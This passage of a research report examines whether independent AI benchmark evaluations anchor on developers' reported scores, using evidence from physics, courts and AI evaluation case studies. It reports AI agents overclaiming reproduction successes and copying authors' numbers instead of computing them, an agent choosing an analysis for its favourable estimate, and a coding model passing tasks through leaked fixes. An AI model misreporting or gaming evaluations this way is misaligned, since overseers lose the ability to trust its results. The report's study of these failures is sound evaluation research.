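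This is an inference from the pattern of results, since nobody recorded when each investigator stopped looking. Isaac also shows that the stated errors were partly to blame. Birge had split the 1935 data into good and bad observations and calculated the ±6 from the good ones. The spread of all the data gives ±13.3, which would put the modern value less than 1.5 standard deviations away. Some of the agreement also came from a legitimate correction for the way light travels through air. It moved the values Anderson and Hüttel had originally published, 299,764 and 299,768, to 299,771, which is closer to the accepted value and also to the true one.

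Birge's erroneous recommendation fits a wider pattern, for which Isaac cites Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986). The stated uncertainties of recommended physical constants kept shrinking, but new values often fell outside the range that earlier recommendations had allowed. That is clear evidence of overconfidence. Anchoring could be one cause, and unforeseen errors could be another.

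People outside the laboratory helped correct the accepted value for the speed of light. During the Second World War, British engineers who guided aircraft by radar found that Birge's value produced systematic errors, which a different value largely removed. Carl Aslakson, who was adapting an American radar system for land surveys, found a similar discrepancy when he compared radar distances with those measured on the ground. Physicists now also use blind analysis, which hides the result from them until they have finished correcting for errors.

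### Scientists rating papers they know

Bornmann and Ganser (2025), in *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, asked 12,041 researchers to rate the quality of a paper they had cited. Some participants saw the paper's citation count, some saw a random code for accessing the questionnaire, and a control group saw neither. Before rating the paper from 1 to 100, the groups that saw a number said whether the paper's quality was higher or lower than that number. Bornmann and Ganser told half of these groups that the number might act as an anchor.

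The random code had a small but clear effect. Each ten points on the code raised the average rating by about 1 point, or by 0.7 points among people who knew the code's purpose. Going from the lowest code to the highest would therefore add seven to ten points, while ratings typically varied by 17 points from person to person. This is equivalent to an anchoring index of roughly 0.1, compared with 0.36 in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment.

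Citation counts had no statistically significant effect on overall quality ratings, whether or not participants knew their purpose. This is surprising if people move toward a number because they think it is informative. A citation count, unlike an access code, provides at least some information about a paper.

The explanation may lie in how Bornmann and Ganser made the comparison. Their main analysis compared different people's ratings of the same paper, which removes differences in quality between papers. Without that control, papers were rated about 0.3 to 0.5 points higher for every ten additional citations. They conclude that citation counts reflect quality, and that seeing the counts did not change the raters' judgments. But the data are also compatible with a modest effect of citations.

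Outside evaluators' results would likewise rise and fall with developers' results even if nobody anchored, because better models do better on both sides' tests.

The finding also depends on the design of the experiment. In an earlier study by Bornmann, Ganser and a third colleague, citation counts appeared to affect ratings but access codes did not. Participants only had to type in the code, without comparing it with the paper's quality, and the different groups rated different papers. The later study added that comparison, and an evaluator who has to explain why a result is above or below the developer's figure makes a similar one. Asking for such an explanation helps find faults, but it may also make anchoring more likely.

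### Courts, and whether expertise helps

Judges and jurors often have to choose a number that no measurement can give, such as the length of a prison sentence or compensation for pain. The prosecutor or the plaintiff usually proposes a number first. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined 29 experimental studies with 8,549 participants. When studies compared people who saw an anchor with a control group that didn't, the average effect was 0.58 standard deviations. This means a random person who saw an anchor would choose a number further in its direction than a random person from the control group about 66% of the time. When studies compared different anchors with each other, the average effect was 0.91 standard deviations. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers found signs of publication bias.

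Most of these studies used members of the public as mock jurors, but professionals can anchor too. Bystranowski and colleagues describe experiments in which participants, including professional judges, moved their sentences toward a prosecutor's demand even when they knew it was random. A plaintiff's demand is more like a developer's claim than a random number is, because it comes from someone with an interest in the outcome and may contain real information. Awards tend to rise with the demand when the evidence stays the same. In some experiments, a higher demand raised the award without making people think the harm was worse, so they do not seem to have treated the demand as evidence about the harm.

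Whether expertise reduces anchoring is disputed:

- Bystranowski and colleagues expected legal professionals to show less anchoring, and found preliminary evidence that expertise may make a difference. They also describe an earlier meta-analysis of negotiation, in which the effect was smaller for professional negotiators, but not significantly so.
- Townson (2019), in *The Anchoring Effect*, a doctoral dissertation, combined 84 effects and found that relevant expertise made anchoring stronger. The legal studies showed a similar pattern.
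- Bornmann and Ganser found that researchers who knew a paper well were affected about as much as those who knew it slightly.
- In the preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, people who felt they knew more about the subject showed less anchoring.

The studies may disagree partly because they differ in their anchors and in what they count as expertise. Experiments with experts usually concern their own work, where the anchor is meaningful, such as a prosecutor's demand or a house's asking price. Townson found that meaningful anchors had a stronger effect in legal studies, so some of the apparent effect of expertise could be an effect of the anchor. Feeling knowledgeable about a quiz question is also different from having spent years in a profession. On this evidence, an AI laboratory or a government should not assume that experienced evaluators can ignore a number they have seen.

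### How far these findings apply to AI evaluation

How closely these professionals resemble AI evaluators depends mostly on whether they can take their own measurements, who pays them, and whether they later learn of their mistakes.

| Who checks | Can they measure it alone? | Does the checked party pay them? | Do they learn of errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditors | They can make their own estimate | Yes | Often, when the real cost or value emerges |
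| Physicists | Yes | No | Yes, but it can take years |
| Scientists rating papers | No, they give an opinion | No | Rarely |
| Judges and jurors | No, they give an opinion | No | Rarely |
| AI evaluators running a benchmark | Yes, with access to the model and settings | Sometimes | Sometimes, if others rerun the test |
| AI evaluators judging thresholds or risks | Only in part | Sometimes | Rarely, unless an incident occurs |

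Physics is the best guide for benchmark scores, because the main danger is stopping the search for faults too soon, as Birge described. Evaluators may be warier of a developer's score than physicists were of an accepted constant, because the developer benefits from a high one. They can also repeat a test much faster than Michelson's collaborators, who spent two years collecting their data. But AI evaluation has no equivalent of wartime radar to reliably expose a wrong score. A company that uses an AI model and finds it worse than expected may blame its own prompts or an unusual task, and never learn that the published score was too high.

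Auditing is a better guide to threshold judgements and risk conclusions, where evaluators review an argument the developer wrote and depend on the developer for much of the evidence. Auditors have trouble challenging management's estimates even though they work under detailed standards, regulators inspect their work, and the standards require them to compare past estimates with what happened. AI evaluators usually can't make that comparison for a risk conclusion, because a year without a catastrophe is consistent with both a correct "low risk" judgement and a wrong one that got lucky.

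Many AI evaluators do this work because they worry about dangerous models, so they may be less inclined than auditors to start out on the side of the company they are checking. That worry could also make them too ready to reject a developer's evidence, but none of these studies measured that risk.

The auditing experiments provide little evidence about the effect of payment. The clients' information influenced participants even though the clients were fictional and no participant stood to lose a real contract. Judges and scientists in the legal and research studies were also influenced, though nobody had paid the judges to agree with the prosecutor or the scientists to agree with an access code. Paying AI evaluators from an independent fund could therefore remove a conflict of interest without removing the influence of developers' claims.

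## How can a developer's score shape an independent benchmark run?

Birge thought physicists looked for errors only until their result came close to the accepted value. An AI evaluator could do the same, because running a benchmark involves many choices, most of which can change the score. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself and publishes the results, describes these choices in detail. Its main example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each.

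### The steps of a run

The evaluator first decides how to word the prompt. Epoch AI compared four software packages that people use to run GPQA Diamond, and no two had the same setup. For example, one tells the model to think step by step, while another only asks for the letter of the answer.

The evaluator also sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The default was 0 in one package, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. That difference isn't statistically significant on 198 questions, and runs with identical settings varied about as much.

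The harness matters far more when a task takes many steps. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. A standard harness works well for comparing models, but testing a model in a leading product such as Anthropic's Claude Code better shows how much it can do.

The model then needs an execution environment, a computer system in which to work. These systems often break. Infrastructure trouble limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. An evaluator in that position has to decide whether to drop the 23 missing problems or count them as failures. A model that solves 70% of the 477 scores 70% under the first method and about 67% under the second. Time limits can also affect scores. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results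 Over Time*, a guide from an open-source collection of benchmarks, describes an update that raised one benchmark's time limit to six minutes per task, and warns that a newer model's higher score could come partly from the extra time.

The evaluator then scores the model's replies. On a multiple-choice test, software usually searches each reply for a letter, and it can miss correct answers in an unexpected format. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Artificial Analysis had changed its rules to accept replies such as "The best answer is A". The change raised Meta's Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 on the firm's index, but raised the larger Llama 4 Maverick only from 49 to 50. Other benchmarks use a second AI model to grade replies, and the choice of grader can also affect the score.

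The evaluator must also choose how to score repeated attempts. AISBench's *Reproducing Dataset Evaluation Results from Large Language Model (LLM) Papers (Technical Reports)*, a guide to a Chinese testing tool, shows sample output for a model that answered each question four times. The model scores 18% if the tool averages the four attempts, and 53.33% if one correct answer in four is enough.

Finally, the evaluator needs access to the model, usually through an online interface (API) run by the developer or another company that hosts the model. Epoch AI found that the choice of host affected the scores of all the open models it tested. Some hosts returned empty replies or cut them off early, and some refused requests when traffic was heavy. One host did not receive the reasoning effort setting for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI considers these faults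 the biggest source of evaluation errors, and they are worst for new models, which evaluators most want to test quickly.

### How a known score enters the procedure

An evaluator often can't tell from a score alone whether the model is weak or the setup is broken, so it helps to have a published score for comparison. Epoch AI writes that people who run benchmarks have to "experiment a lot, trying to replicate known scores with third-party APIs". They may prefer an outside host to the developer's own service because it keeps private test questions more secure. If they check the host on a public benchmark and then run a private one, the developer's public score has helped them choose the host, even though they have no developer's score to compare with their private result.

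AISBench's guide goes further by explaining how to reproduce a developer's reported score, the GPQA result that DeepSeek published for its R1 model. The user copies DeepSeek's maximum answer length (32,768 tokens, or word fragments), temperature of 0.6, prompt, and methods for extracting answers and averaging repeated attempts. This makes the outside run less independent of DeepSeek's method, but it needn't involve anchoring, because the settings come from DeepSeek's documentation and users can fix them all before seeing their own result.

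Reuel and colleagues found that developers often don't publish a setting. An evaluator then has to guess it, and may have little besides the developer's score for judging which guess is right.

Inspect Evals, the collection of benchmarks mentioned above, required this kind of comparison. AISI created it with the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, and volunteers rewrote published benchmarks to run in AISI's testing software. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, explain that contributors ran leading models on part of each new version and checked that the results matched "reference implementations" within 5%. They had to investigate larger deviations, which were fairly common because benchmark authors often left out details such as the temperature.

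The reference result here is usually the benchmark authors' result, not the model developer's launch score. Inspect Evals' *Make an Evaluation Report*, a set of instructions for AI agents, takes its reference results from "the original paper or leaderboard". But the two can be the same, because AI companies also publish benchmarks. If OpenAI introduces a benchmark and reports its own models' scores, the reference result for those models is self-reported.

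The check uses a model with a known result to test whether the rewritten benchmark works, rather than to confirm a developer's claim. It doesn't use a new model's launch score, but testers keep the settings that reproduced the old result when they test the new model.

The rules have since changed, and Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* has no 5% margin. It tells contributors to compare results with any reference implementations and to document discrepancies and their causes. It still says the project expects published results for at least one leading model, so that it can check for "similar performance". The project, which the London nonprofit Generality Labs maintains, no longer accepts code for new benchmarks. It now takes code changes only from pre-approved contributors, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the page for the 23 November release.

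### Why a mismatch gets more attention than a match

Under the 5% rule, only results outside the margin led to an investigation. That saves effort, but it tilts results toward the reference in the way Birge described.

The rule could also start a search when nothing was wrong. To save money, contributors often tested only 10–20% of a benchmark's questions. Suppose a model's true score on a 200-question benchmark is 70%, the same as the reference. A run on 40 of the questions would still miss the reference by more than five percentage points about a third of the time, by chance. A contributor who then changed a harmless setting and drew another 40 questions might get a match and credit the change. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that small samples add noise. The project's guide to comparing results over time suggests a more flexible rule that treats differences of up to about two standard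 errors as noise.

Other projects also give surprising results extra scrutiny. In the *ICML 2026 Open Reproductions* challenge, AI agents tried to reproduce papers from a machine learning conference. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that the challenge's organisers re-verified every claim that a paper's result was false. That is a reasonable precaution before accusing someone of a false result. The challenge's automated judge also had instructions to distrust all the agents' assessments of their own work. But a mistaken confirmation would still have received one check fewer than a mistaken falsification.

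An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose an evaluator can choose from many reasonable settings, and the results across them follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 4. The developer has reported 80. The evaluator tries one setting, stops if the result is within five points of 80, and otherwise tries another, up to five in total.

Each run has about a 10.6% chance of landing between 75 and 85. The chance of getting a match within five runs is therefore:

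1 − (1 − 0.106)⁵ ≈ 0.43

About 43% of such efforts stop on a match, and those results average 76.9. If the other evaluators report their last run, their results average 69.2. The overall average is:

(0.43 × 76.9) + (0.57 × 69.2) ≈ 72.5

Every setting was defensible and nobody made up a result. Even so, the average is 2.5 points too high, and more than four in ten evaluators would say they had confirmed a score ten points above the typical result.

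A smaller exaggeration can distort the results more. If the developer had reported 76 instead of 80, about 92% of the efforts would end in a match and the overall average would rise to 73.3, because results near 76 are much easier to find. If the developer had reported 70, the average would stay at 70, but the standard deviation of the published results would shrink from 4 to about 2.6. The evaluators' results would then seem to agree more closely than their methods allow, as Birge's eight measurements of the speed of light did.

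No published study appears to have measured how often AI evaluators work this way. Real evaluators usually choose settings based on some idea of what went wrong, rather than at random, and may find the problem.

### The case for checking against a known score

Now suppose the developer's 80 is correct, but the outside host cuts off one answer in eight before the model finishes. The evaluator would get about 70, as in the illustration above. This time the extra search for a fault is useful, because an evaluator who published 70 without it would mislead people about the model.

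This situation may well be more common. Nearly all the faults that Epoch AI found with hosts lower the score, because a refused request or an incomplete answer counts as a failure. The scoring rule that Artificial Analysis corrected also made models look worse than they were. If most faults lower scores, a result well below the developer's is a good reason to look for a fault.

Research on AI agents gives some direct evidence that knowing a published number helps in reproducing a result. Salunkhe and colleagues asked four agents to reproduce results from 100 machine learning papers, with each agent attempting each paper once. The most common error, in 63 of 400 attempts, was to rebuild a paper's method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In the successful attempts that had to rebuild a method, the agents checked the rebuilt part against a published number before spending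 much computing time on it.

Some faults raise scores, though, and comparing the result with a developer's high score is a poor way to catch them. An agent with web access may find the benchmark's answers online, or exploit a mistake in the environment to pass a task without solving it. If the developer reported 80 and such a fault raises the evaluator's score from 70 to 80, the evaluator has no mismatch to investigate.

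A cut-off answer is visible in the run's log and needs fixing whatever the score is, but changing from one reasonable temperature to another doesn't correct an error. Some existing checks apply regardless of the score. Except in extreme cases, Epoch AI resolves all errors from the host before it publishes a result on its benchmarking site. Abbas and colleagues describe how people in the Inspect Evals project read logs for broken tools, which lower scores, and for signs of cheating, which raises them.

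### Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA Diamond scores

If outside runs drift toward developers' figures, the two sets of scores should agree closely. They do on GPQA Diamond, where Epoch AI compared its own scores with the published ones for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The models were released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference | Standard error |
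|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic over-estimation is rare. Mistral had not published a GPQA score for its model, so the figure in that row comes from an outside evaluator whose result Mistral endorsed. The other seven scores are self-reported.

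With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a gap had to reach roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant, so the comparison would have missed the 2.5-point shift in the illustration above.

The test may also be less sensitive than it needed to be. Standard errors of this size are about what we would expect from chance in the selection of the benchmark's 198 questions. But if both sides used the same questions, that chance affected both scores, and the uncertainty about the difference between them would be smaller than these standard errors suggest.

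Six of the seven self-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's. This is weak evidence of a pattern, because even with no real difference, at least six of the seven would differ in the same direction about one time in eight. The average gap was only 1.1 points, which could mean that developers report slightly favourable runs, or that they are slightly better than Epoch AI at getting good answers from their own models.

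This close agreement could come from accurate work on both sides, or from an evaluator looking for bugs only while its score was far from the developer's. Both could be true, since an evaluator might use a developer's accurate score to find a real fault. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, because they don't show how many runs or corrections came before each result, or why they were made. Epoch AI notes that the comparison would not reveal a systematic bias in its own method.

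Accurate reporting seems more likely to explain most of the agreement. GPQA Diamond is a simple test, and changing the prompt and temperature made little difference in Epoch AI's experiment, so evaluators have few ways to move the score. The result is therefore weak evidence about benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, where evaluators have much more freedom and the harness alone can move a score by more than ten points. Epoch AI also says its scores sometimes differ from those others report.

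### AI agents that run evaluations

AI agents now do part of an evaluator's work. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* recommends them for preparing reports, reviewing whether a benchmark measures what it should, and reading run logs. When preparing a report, the agent is instructed to check the original paper and choose models that will show whether the new version replicates its results. The sample results table puts a "Reference" score beside each new one and shows the difference, so the agent sees the known score as it works. By default a person starts the main run, and a person must also review any code the agent writes.

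Agents may also get explicit rules about which results to distrust. Under the review instructions in *Scientist World* (2026), a system for training and testing AI research agents, a reproduced score is suspect if it is dramatically higher than the paper's, or more than ten times larger or smaller. A dramatically higher score often does mean the agent made the task too easy. But rules like these, like the 5% rule, direct attention to mismatches.

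Researchers have repeatedly found anchoring in language models. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) tested six open-source models and found that estimates mostly moved toward the anchor, though the size of the shift varied greatly between models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which unconfident models were susceptible to anchors even when their answer was right, while confident ones could resist even when they were wrong.

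The closest experiment to AI evaluation tested models that grade other models' answers. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt added that the answer was a revision and gave a score for the earlier version, which the researchers chose at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop, 0.71 points, and the share of answers it passed fell by 22 percentage points. Code review was the least affected of the four task types, with an average drop of 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for the others.

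This may not be anchoring in the usual sense. When GPT-4.1 graded a creative writing task, its scores were almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. It may have treated either score as a sign that someone had already rejected the work. On a summarising task, however, GPT-4.1 gave higher scores when the earlier scores were higher. The experiment included no high anchors, so it doesn't show whether a flattering score from a developer would raise a grader's score.

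A second experiment used 441 real messages with known answers, which a company's classifier had sorted by whether they complied with the company's rules. The classifier was right only about half the time. When GPT-4.1 rechecked the classifier's mistakes, it corrected 21.6% of them without seeing the earlier label and 11.3% when it saw the wrong label. Seeing a wrong label also made it change about 10% of the answers it had otherwise got right.

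Telling the model in the prompt to ignore the earlier information is an unreliable safeguard. It prevented the average loss of accuracy with the messages but did not reduce the drop in scores on the summarising task. Asking the model to reason step by step made that drop larger.

A known score can also help a grader. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) gives the grader a scored example to make its use of the scale more consistent. But that example is a different answer from the one being graded, so its score isn't a claim about what the new score should be.

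The agents in the study by Salunkhe and colleagues carried out the whole run, not just the grading, and knew from the start which number they were supposed to reach. They reported success in 128 attempts, while a separate AI auditor that checked the evidence confirmed 73. In nine attempts, the main failure was that the agent had repeated a number from the authors' files instead of producing its own. Some agents also claimed too little. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes when the auditor confirmed 10, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

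Unlike the evaluator in the illustration, these agents usually stopped when they could have gone on trying settings until the number matched. In 76 attempts they followed the method faithfully and got a result outside the permitted margin, and unsuccessful attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so it doesn't show what the strongest agents would do.

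Two studies of agents that analyse social science data have mixed results. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports an experiment in which two agents were told to choose, from several defensible analyses, the one that best fitted a hypothesis. The instruction barely changed their estimates, and for one agent it affected only the written verdict. This suggests that an agent could report more agreement with a developer's score than its own numbers justify.

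*Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran the same analysis on six measures of attitudes to welfare and picked one because it had "the clearest negative estimate". The paper estimates that the agent was more than twice as likely to select its original analysis if the result was statistically significant. The researchers could work this out because the agent's logs recorded the analyses it tried and the reasons it gave.

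## When outside tests departed from developers' figures, what explained the gap?

Epoch AI's scores on GPQA Diamond were close to developers' own, but outsiders have published very different results on other tests. The table lists seven cases since December 2024, each with a different main cause. In most of them, both sides' figures were probably correct for the conditions each side used.

| Model | Test | Developer's figure | Later or outside figure | Main cause of the gap |
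|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% | More computing power and a different version |
| Llama 4 Maverick | LMArena | 2nd place | 32nd place | A version the public did not get |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 62.7% | A different harness |
| Claude Fable 5 | GPQA Diamond | 94% | 93.18% or 55.56% | Safeguards that block the test |
| IQuest-Coder | SWE-bench Verified | 81.4% | 76.2% | A flawed test environment |
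| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Several | Level with models 2 months old | Level with a model 8 months old | A different choice of benchmarks |
| Kimi K3 | AA-Omniscience | None | 51% hallucination rate | An omitted measure |

### More computing power and a different version: o3

OpenAI presented its o3 model in a livestream in December 2024. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said o3 could get over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built. He said this was "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing power for each answer. The next-best model could solve only about 2% of the problems.

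OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch AI tested that version and published a score of about 10% on 18 April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The gap between that score and OpenAI's figure is about four times what chance in the choice of questions would typically produce, so something else must have changed.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing power or different questions. OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used an updated private set, which contains 290 according to the benchmark description republished by Our World in Data. But OpenAI's December results also included a lower score for o3 on the earlier problems, close to Epoch AI's 10%, so the new questions are unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

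OpenAI replied that it had released a version "tuned for speed", according to *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025). ARC Prize, a nonprofit that had tested the December version on a different benchmark, also said the public model was not the one it had tested. No published test separates the effect of the new version from that of computing power.

Epoch AI had a financial reason to avoid embarrassing OpenAI. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI funded the benchmark and commissioned the 300 problems at its core. Epoch AI still published a result less than half OpenAI's best-known figure. So a well-known number and a financial tie don't always stop an evaluator from reporting a lower one, at least on a test where each problem has a definite answer.

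### A version the public did not get: Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, its announcement gave Llama 4 Maverick a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That rating put the model in second place. The announcement said the rating came from an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. LMArena added the downloadable version later that month, and it ranked 32nd.

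LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, also denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. This doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because choosing the best variant for each test is different from training a model on the answers. But it suggests that the problem went beyond LMArena. An outsider who reran Meta's other benchmarks on the downloadable model might have got a lower score and wrongly blamed their own setup.

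Meta's claim had little chance of influencing LMArena's result. Voters don't learn which model wrote an answer until after they vote.

### A different harness: GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it claimed that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and "saturates" the benchmark, meaning that almost nothing is left to solve (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games, and a model has to discover each game's rules and goal by playing it.

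ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, measured both the 99.9% and a much lower 62.7%. It published both scores on the day Astra launched, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the gap to the harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher score came from a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own model to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

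ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness (costs are to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
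| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Memory probably explains the higher scores. The standard harness keeps only what the model writes down, and a model that has to work out a game's rules does much worse when it forgets its earlier reasoning. The higher scores did not come from spending more, since the run with the Provider Adapter was cheaper at every level and used 49% fewer tokens on games that Astra solved with both harnesses.

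The 99.9% is a better guide to what Astra can do with OpenAI's own tools, while the 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with a rival that ARC Prize tested only with the standard harness. ARC Prize also thinks that an artificial general intelligence, a system that could learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. It now plans to list both kinds of result on its leaderboard, with labels. OpenAI later edited its launch post.

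An evaluator who stopped changing harnesses once the score matched OpenAI's would have published only the 99.9%, and readers would not have learned how much that score depended on the harness.

### Safeguards that block the test: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes it as a Mythos-class model "that we've made safe for general use". Its safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen each prompt for subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the prompts they flag. Testers who use the API get a refusal instead, unless they turn on a fallback to Opus 4.8.

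On GPQA Diamond, the gap between Anthropic's figure and Vals AI's depended on how Vals AI, a testing company, handled refusals. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives Anthropic's launch score as 94%. Vals AI got 93.18%, but its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that Vals AI had used the fallback because the model refused so many questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

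These two scores give a rough idea of what happened on the benchmark's 198 questions. A score of 55.56% is 110 correct answers, and 93.18% is about 185, so about 75 correct answers came from Opus 4.8. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives Opus 4.8 a score of 90.9% on the same benchmark. If Opus 4.8 did equally well on the questions it took over, there were about 82 of them:

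75 / 0.909 ≈ 82

Fable 5 would then have answered the other 116 questions itself and got 110 right, or about 95%. That is close to Anthropic's 94%, though the refused questions may have been harder or easier than the rest. Anthropic's figure therefore seems a fair measure of the model's ability, but someone sending it science questions through the API without the fallback would get a correct answer only a little over half the time.

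Other testers handled the safeguards differently. Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers in its index, where they affected roughly 8% of tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted. Counting refusals as failures lowered Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The effect on a score therefore depends mostly on how many questions fall in the restricted subjects.

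CAISI could measure more of the abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because it tested versions without the outer layer of safeguards. Ordinary testers still face refusals, which remained frequent in September, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The refusal rate can also depend on the harness. LatchBio, a biology software company, found in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* that the model refused 49.3% of one benchmark's tasks with one harness and 16.8% with another.

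### A flawed test environment: IQuest-Coder

In the first days of 2026, IQuestLab attracted attention with IQuest-Coder-V1, a fairly small coding model that anyone could download. IQuestLab reported that it scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of much larger models. The benchmark tests whether a model can fix real bugs from open-source software projects. Programmers have already written a correct fix for each bug.

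The model had found some of those fixes. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* explains that the test environment included each project's complete change history, including changes that programmers had made after the bug report. A developer known as Xeophon pointed this out on X. Hacker News users credited everyone in Xeophon's thread with solving the puzzle, and noted that IQuestLab had published the logs of its runs. Some were inclined to see an honest oversight, but one asked how the researchers could have missed it if they had looked at even a single output.

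IQuestLab ran the test again in the official environment and got 76.2%, which is 5.2 percentage points below its original score, or about 26 of the benchmark's 500 problems. AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* attributes the original error to outdated environment files. IQuestLab's public code page, also titled *IQuest-Coder-V1*, now gives the lower score, which is still self-reported, and provides the evaluation code and logs.

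In this case the original number was wrong as a measure of the model's ability. An outsider who used the same outdated files would probably have got a similar score and called it a successful replication. Xeophon and the others found the problem by asking how the model had reached its answers. Preparing the environment independently also protects against this error. Before running a model, Epoch AI deletes all project history from after the original bug report, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

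SWE-bench's makers have fixed the flaw, but it was not the benchmark's only one. OpenAI later investigated the benchmark and concluded that it was no longer a meaningful measure of software development ability (*Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*).

### A different choice of benchmarks: DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, in April 2026. DeepSeek's technical report described it as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

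The disagreement was not about DeepSeek's arithmetic. CAISI ran the model on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score to rule out a faulty setup. The gap appeared on tests that DeepSeek had not included in its report. CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 show the pattern:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
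| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Translating programs into another language | 60% | 44% |
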